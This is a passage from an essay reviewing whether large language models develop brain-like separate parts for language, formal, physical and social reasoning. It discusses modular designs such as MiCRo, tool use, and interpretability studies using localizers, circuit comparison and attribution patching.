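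Ivanova bases her case for combining words with images mostly on the brain, where the systems for reasoning and world knowledge work on pictures as well as sentences. Her slides illustrate this with requests to DALL-E, an image generator, such as "five elephants playing, a cartoon", which requires counting as well as drawing. *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (2025) cautions that a system can accept text, images and sound without having specialised parts for different kinds of thinking. The paper argues for modular design on practical grounds, because engineers can more easily understand and control a modular system and can replace one part without rebuilding the rest.

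These are mainly reasons to use separate parts, which need not resemble the brain's. A theorem prover works nothing like the multiple demand network, and a database works nothing like human memory. Ivanova gave a more specific reason for copying the brain when she told the McGovern Institute that a system with a similar broad organisation "might be more aligned with humans down the road".

In AI research, an aligned system is usually one that acts as people intend. The closest evidence for Ivanova's remark is about whether a system behaves as people do, which is a different question. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested MiCRo on CogBench, which puts LLMs through seven classic psychology experiments. On average, the larger versions of MiCRo behaved more like people than the two comparison models did, while the smaller versions were about level with them. The similarity score falls when a model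 does better than people, just as it does when a model does worse. A high score therefore shows that a model resembles people, but not that it acts as they intend, since people do not always act as others would wish.

MiCRo may be more relevant to alignment because its users can favour or suppress an expert without changing the prompt. When the researchers switched off the social expert, the replies in their examples became more analytical and less empathetic. This lets people steer the model, but it works equally well for someone who wants to make it less considerate.

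Copying the brain also requires knowing which of its features matter. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, point out that the brain has two hemispheres, yet people who lose one early in life can develop close to normal abilities. Modularity could also be incidental to those abilities. Brain activity uses a lot of energy, and evolution may have favoured specialised areas because they let most neurons stay quiet at any moment. Training does not penalise an LLM for using more of its neurons, so this reason for modularity would not apply.

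### The objection from general methods

Mahowald and colleagues concede that modularity is not strictly necessary. Some researchers go further and expect general methods, given enough data and computation, to make built-in structure pointless. Wong and colleagues attribute the most extreme version of this view, the "scaling hypothesis", to Branwen (2022). According to this hypothesis, people express so much of their thinking in language that a system able to predict text well enough would need an internal model of all of cognition. Designers would then not have to decide where the reasoning should happen.

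Earlier attempts at built-in structure support this objection. Wong and colleagues, who favour such structure, acknowledge that researchers used to design a separate representation for each narrow subject without showing how the approach could extend to everything people know. They see the same weakness in tool augmentation, which they call "a menagerie of bespoke representations and tools". They propose using one general programming language for every subject.

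The results from *LINC* can support either side. StarCoder+ with the prover beat GPT-4 with chain of thought by ten percentage points on ProofWriter, even though StarCoder+ was probably much smaller. That suggests the right structure can make up for size. But on FOLIO the prover's advantage shrank as the LLMs improved, and with GPT-4 it disappeared. The success of reasoning models also favours general methods.

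The best reply is that the objection concerns how to build a system, and general training could still produce separate parts without anyone planning them. Han and colleagues report that this happens in ordinary LLMs. If they are right, the scaling hypothesis and emergent modularity could both be true, and the objection would count mainly against parts that designers specify in advance, like MiCRo's four experts.

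The case for tools has to be different, because a sufficiently capable LLM might do their work itself. Tools would still be useful, because an interpreter can multiply large numbers exactly with very little computation, and a prover guarantees that its deductions follow from the formulas it receives. People who can do long division still use calculators for much the same reasons. This is a good argument for tools, but it does not depend on how the brain is organised.

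### Tools and brain networks

An LLM has to do some reasoning before it can call a tool. To write 6 − 3 + 1, it has to recognise that the story requires arithmetic, that flying away means subtraction and that coming back means addition. In Mahowald and colleagues' terms, this is already functional competence. The LLM failed in the same way when it left out the fact about Harry, which every reader knows but the premises did not mention.

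The division between language and reasoning appears to be different in the brain than in an LLM with an interpreter. In Ivanova's code-reading study, the multiple demand network did most of the processing, and writing a program probably takes at least as much reasoning as reading one. An LLM that writes a program for an interpreter is therefore doing something that seems to depend largely on the reasoning system in the brain. In this respect, it is more like a person with a calculator than a language network connected to a multiple demand network.

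Wong and colleagues offer a reason to draw the line elsewhere. They argue that understanding a sentence means translating it into a form that the rest of the mind can reason with, so the translation belongs to language. The *LINC* experiments give this some support, since LLMs could often write formulas without being able to work out what followed from them. But a translator that has to know that Harry is a person needs knowledge of the world as well as of English. Adding a tool moves calculation or deduction out of the LLM but leaves the knowledge and reasoning needed to set up the problem inside it. Whether that knowledge and reasoning are separate from language depends on how the network is organised.

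## Do language models develop separate parts on their own?

Mahowald and colleagues ended their 2024 paper with a list of open questions, including "How modular are today's LLMs?" Developers don't design ordinary LLMs to separate language from reasoning, so any such division must have formed during training. Mahowald and colleagues suggested looking for one with mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network.

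Researchers can examine an LLM far more closely than a brain. They can record the activity of every unit, and they can find out what a group of units does by disabling it or replacing its activity, which is called ablation. Neuroscientists usually have to infer what a part of the brain does from the effects of strokes.

### A localizer for LLMs

In the first of three main studies, *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a method from brain scanning. They gave 18 LLMs 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each 12 items long. They ranked each model's units by how much more active the units were for the sentences than for the non-words, and treated the top 1% as the model's language network.

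They then disabled these units in ten models with up to 13 billion parameters. Given the words "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B normally continues "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units it wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still finished the sentence correctly after losing the same number of randomly chosen units. Across the ten models, disabling just the 0.125% of units most selective for language clearly lowered scores on three sets of language tests. Like the brain's language network, the units responded more to sentences than to equations or computer code.

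The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. The team looked for units involved in demanding thought by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for units involved in social reasoning by comparing stories about people's false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Removing the arithmetic units impaired mathematics as expected in only three of ten models, and removing the social reasoning units impaired social reasoning as expected in only four.

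A follow-up by Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the reasoning experiments on 11 LLMs and five models that also accept images, with more discouraging results. Removing the most active units generally did no more harm than removing random ones. On a mathematics test, removing the least active units did the most harm. The units found with arithmetic mattered more for social reasoning than the units found with stories about beliefs. These results could mean that the models have no separate parts for reasoning, but the method is also a likely cause, since the arithmetic covered only addition and subtraction and there were only ten stories of each kind.

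The language result is open to doubt too. In any LLM, a few units have activations up to 20 times larger than those of other units in the same layer. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) argue in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that a search for large differences in activity tends to pick out these units, and that setting them to zero can severely impair a model whatever their function.

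Even if the units do serve language, removing them can't show whether reasoning survives without language. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model that can't understand sentences can't do any task posed in words. Researchers can use drawings to test a person with global aphasia, but they can test a text-only LLM only through text.

### Comparing circuits

In the second study, published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits instead. A circuit is a small set of connections between a model's components that can do a task almost by itself.

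One of their tasks was to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb such as "are". To test a possible circuit, the researchers ran the model on this phrase but replaced the activity in every connection outside the circuit with activity recorded from "The key on the cabinet", which needs "is". If the model still preferred "are", the circuit contained what the task required. The team accepted circuits that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. The circuit for matching verbs to subjects used an average of only 0.7% of the model's connections.

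The researchers found circuits for five formal tasks and five functional ones in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The formal tasks included forming the plural of an invented word, such as "trult". The functional tasks included remembering which box held an apple and choosing a plausible end date for a war that began in 1842. To compare the circuits, the researchers measured overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They also ran each circuit on the other circuit's task and scored its performance. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it contributes nothing.

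| Pair of tasks | Overlap (median) | Score on the other's task (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

By the first measure, the models lack a counterpart to the brain's language network. That network handles both grammar and word meaning, so if the models had a counterpart, their circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily, but they overlapped barely more than other pairs of circuits. The functional tasks were posed in words, which might have hidden a real division, so the team also tested bare sums such as "25 + 3 =" in one model. The circuit for these sums still overlapped slightly with the circuits for formal tasks. Most of what the circuits shared was a "backbone" of feed-forward components, which appear in every layer of the model.

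The second measure supports Ivanova's view more. The scores were low throughout, but a circuit for one formal task was usually better at another formal task than at a functional one. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one group, and the division became clearer when they analysed individual neurons instead of connections. Hanna and colleagues consider this measure at least as informative as overlap, because two tasks can share a connection that is vital to one and marginal to the other.

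The team left out social reasoning because the models were too weak at it. The functional tasks also mixed abilities that the brain handles in different networks, so the study could not show whether different kinds of reasoning separate from one another in the models.

### Attribution patching

In August 2026, Han and colleagues at MIT released the third and largest study, which tested this finer division. They used 46 tasks: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. Each domain corresponds to a different network in the human brain. They ran the tasks on six models from four model families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, all fine-tuned to follow instructions.

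Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 = 101 and 86 + 16 = 102. To find out whether a neuron matters for addition, researchers could run the model on the first sum, give that neuron the activation it has on the second, and see whether the model's answer shifts from 101 towards 102. Doing this separately for every neuron would take more than a million runs for each pair of sums.

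Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Each neuron gets a score:

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is how much the model's preference for 101 over 102 would change if the neuron became slightly more active. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on 86 + 15 and 0.5 on 86 + 16, and its gradient is 0.2. Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.2, or 0.3. A neuron that is equally active for both sums scores zero, as does one whose activity has no effect on the answer. The score is approximate because it assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activation.

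For each task, the team added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They then measured how much these sets overlapped between tasks.

### Four groups of neurons

Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of their top neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. A standard clustering method that grouped the tasks by overlap alone nearly reproduced the four domains. Arithmetic also shared more neurons with code than with physical reasoning, which fits Ivanova's finding that people read code mostly with the multiple demand network.

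Attribution patching only estimates which neurons matter, so the researchers checked the estimates by ablation. They took the top neurons for one task and, while the model worked on another task, replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from the alternative version of the problem. If the two tasks depend on the same neurons, this should push the model towards the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

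| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 (difference not significant) |

Formal reasoning strongly affects the overall averages because it accounts for about two-thirds of the pairs within a domain. Many of its tasks are also very similar, such as adding two numbers and adding three. The evidence for a separate social part is much weaker.

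Language separated most cleanly from the other abilities. Disrupting the language neurons hardly affected reasoning, even though many of the reasoning problems were in words. The researchers asked one model how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. When they disabled its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes and wrote words such as "entangment". When they disabled its physical reasoning neurons instead, it wrote fluently but reached the wrong conclusions. This is a single example, but it resembles the contrast between aphasia and semantic dementia.

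The separation might have come from the wording of the tests, since social problems mention people and feelings while physical ones mention objects and materials. Han and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. It scored 77% on the language tasks but at most 9% in any reasoning domain, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it usually gave the same answer to both versions of a problem. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Measures of how similar the prompts were in meaning also reproduced the four domains less well than the neurons in the main analysis did.

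GPT-2 is a good check on the test materials. It is weaker evidence that separation develops as a model learns to reason, because it is also about 200 times smaller than the next-smallest model and had no instruction training. Following one model through training would test this idea more directly.

### How separate the parts are

These groups of neurons are mixed together in the middle and later layers rather than forming separate compartments, although language neurons are also common in the early layers. Even two tasks in the same domain share fewer than half of their top neurons, while tasks in different domains share far more than the 0.1% or less expected by chance.

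The division also depends on how many neurons the researchers count. Overlap is 5.4 times as high within domains as across them among the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times as high among the top 5%. The specialised neurons are therefore a small minority among neurons that contribute a little to many tasks. This may help explain why Hanna and colleagues saw so little difference in overlap, since a circuit has to include enough of the network to do the task. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It finds distinct clusters of modules in LLMs, but not the highly localised specialisation of some biological systems, and compares the LLMs' organisation to that of bird and small mammal brains.

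Attribution patching also misses some of what the domains may share. Many neurons probably help to process "86" and the plus sign, but they score zero if they behave the same way for both sums. The researchers measured neurons at the last token before the answer, when the model has already done most of its reading. Their results show that different neurons determine the answers to different kinds of problem, but the model could still use many of the same neurons to understand those problems.

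The comparison with the brain is partly an assumption. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has scanned people doing many of the 46 tasks, so they assigned those tasks to brain networks based on what each network is generally known to do. The match between models and brains is best supported for grammar, arithmetic and code, where scans exist, and more speculative for a task such as judging whether a bar of soap will melt.

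All the tasks also required a short, immediate answer. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and each step may need grammar, logic and knowledge of the world. The same neurons might remain separate over a long chain of thought, or the model might combine them in ways that a one-step test can't detect.

### Interference or energy

Han and colleagues propose that if LLMs do divide up their work, the separation serves to limit interference. It cannot serve to save energy, as it may in the brain. Their example is a model predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel. The model may have to rule out suspects by deduction, work out their motives and judge whether a bullet could have come through the window, all while keeping track of the grammar. If the same neurons represented all of this, the signals could get mixed up. Interference could also occur during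 training, when an adjustment that improves the model's arithmetic might damage what it has learned about people. Using different neurons for different work would reduce both problems.

The explanation is plausible, and neural networks are known to have trouble learning new things without overwriting old ones. But the study did not measure or vary interference. A direct test would train similar models on material that requires several kinds of reasoning together or only one at a time, then compare how far their neurons separate. The separation could also come from the training text, because people often write about arithmetic and about feelings in different places, and a model could learn that division from them. In that case, brains and LLMs would not have arrived at the same design independently.

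### Whether the separation is needed

Ablation shows that a model needs certain neurons for a task, but not that those neurons must be separate from the ones it uses for other tasks. A model with thoroughly mixed neurons might reason just as well, and none of the three studies compared equally trained models that differed only in how separate their parts were. The nearest comparison comes from MiCRo, the LLM with four built-in experts, whose largest version did slightly worse than an undivided model.

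Before they began, Hanna and colleagues wrote that if models that struggle with functional tasks already keep them apart from formal ones, separation may not be enough to improve functional abilities. Later evidence strengthens this concern. The six models that Han and colleagues studied, released in 2024 and early 2025, were not reasoning models, but they already had distinct neurons for formal reasoning. Developers still made later models much better at mathematics by training them to use long chains of thought. That training may also have sharpened the separation, but nobody has shown that it did.

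The strongest evidence comes partly from people who helped make the original argument. Fedorenko co-wrote both the 2024 paper and the 2026 study, and Nancy Kanwisher, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, advised on the 2026 study. Ivanova was not involved in that study, although three of its social tasks are adapted from her EWoK test. Hanna and colleagues, who had no part in the original argument but discussed their paper with Mahowald and Ivanova, found a weaker division in smaller models.

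The findings support Ivanova's case for modularity that emerges in training, but they weaken her case for building it in. Mahowald and colleagues had predicted that an LLM with both kinds of competence might need separate mechanisms for them, and the more capable models do seem to have developed some. But they did so through ordinary training, and the divisions were similar across four model families. If separation tends to form anyway, engineers have less reason to design it, and the failure that the 2024 paper's "most fail-safe path" is meant to prevent may be uncommon.
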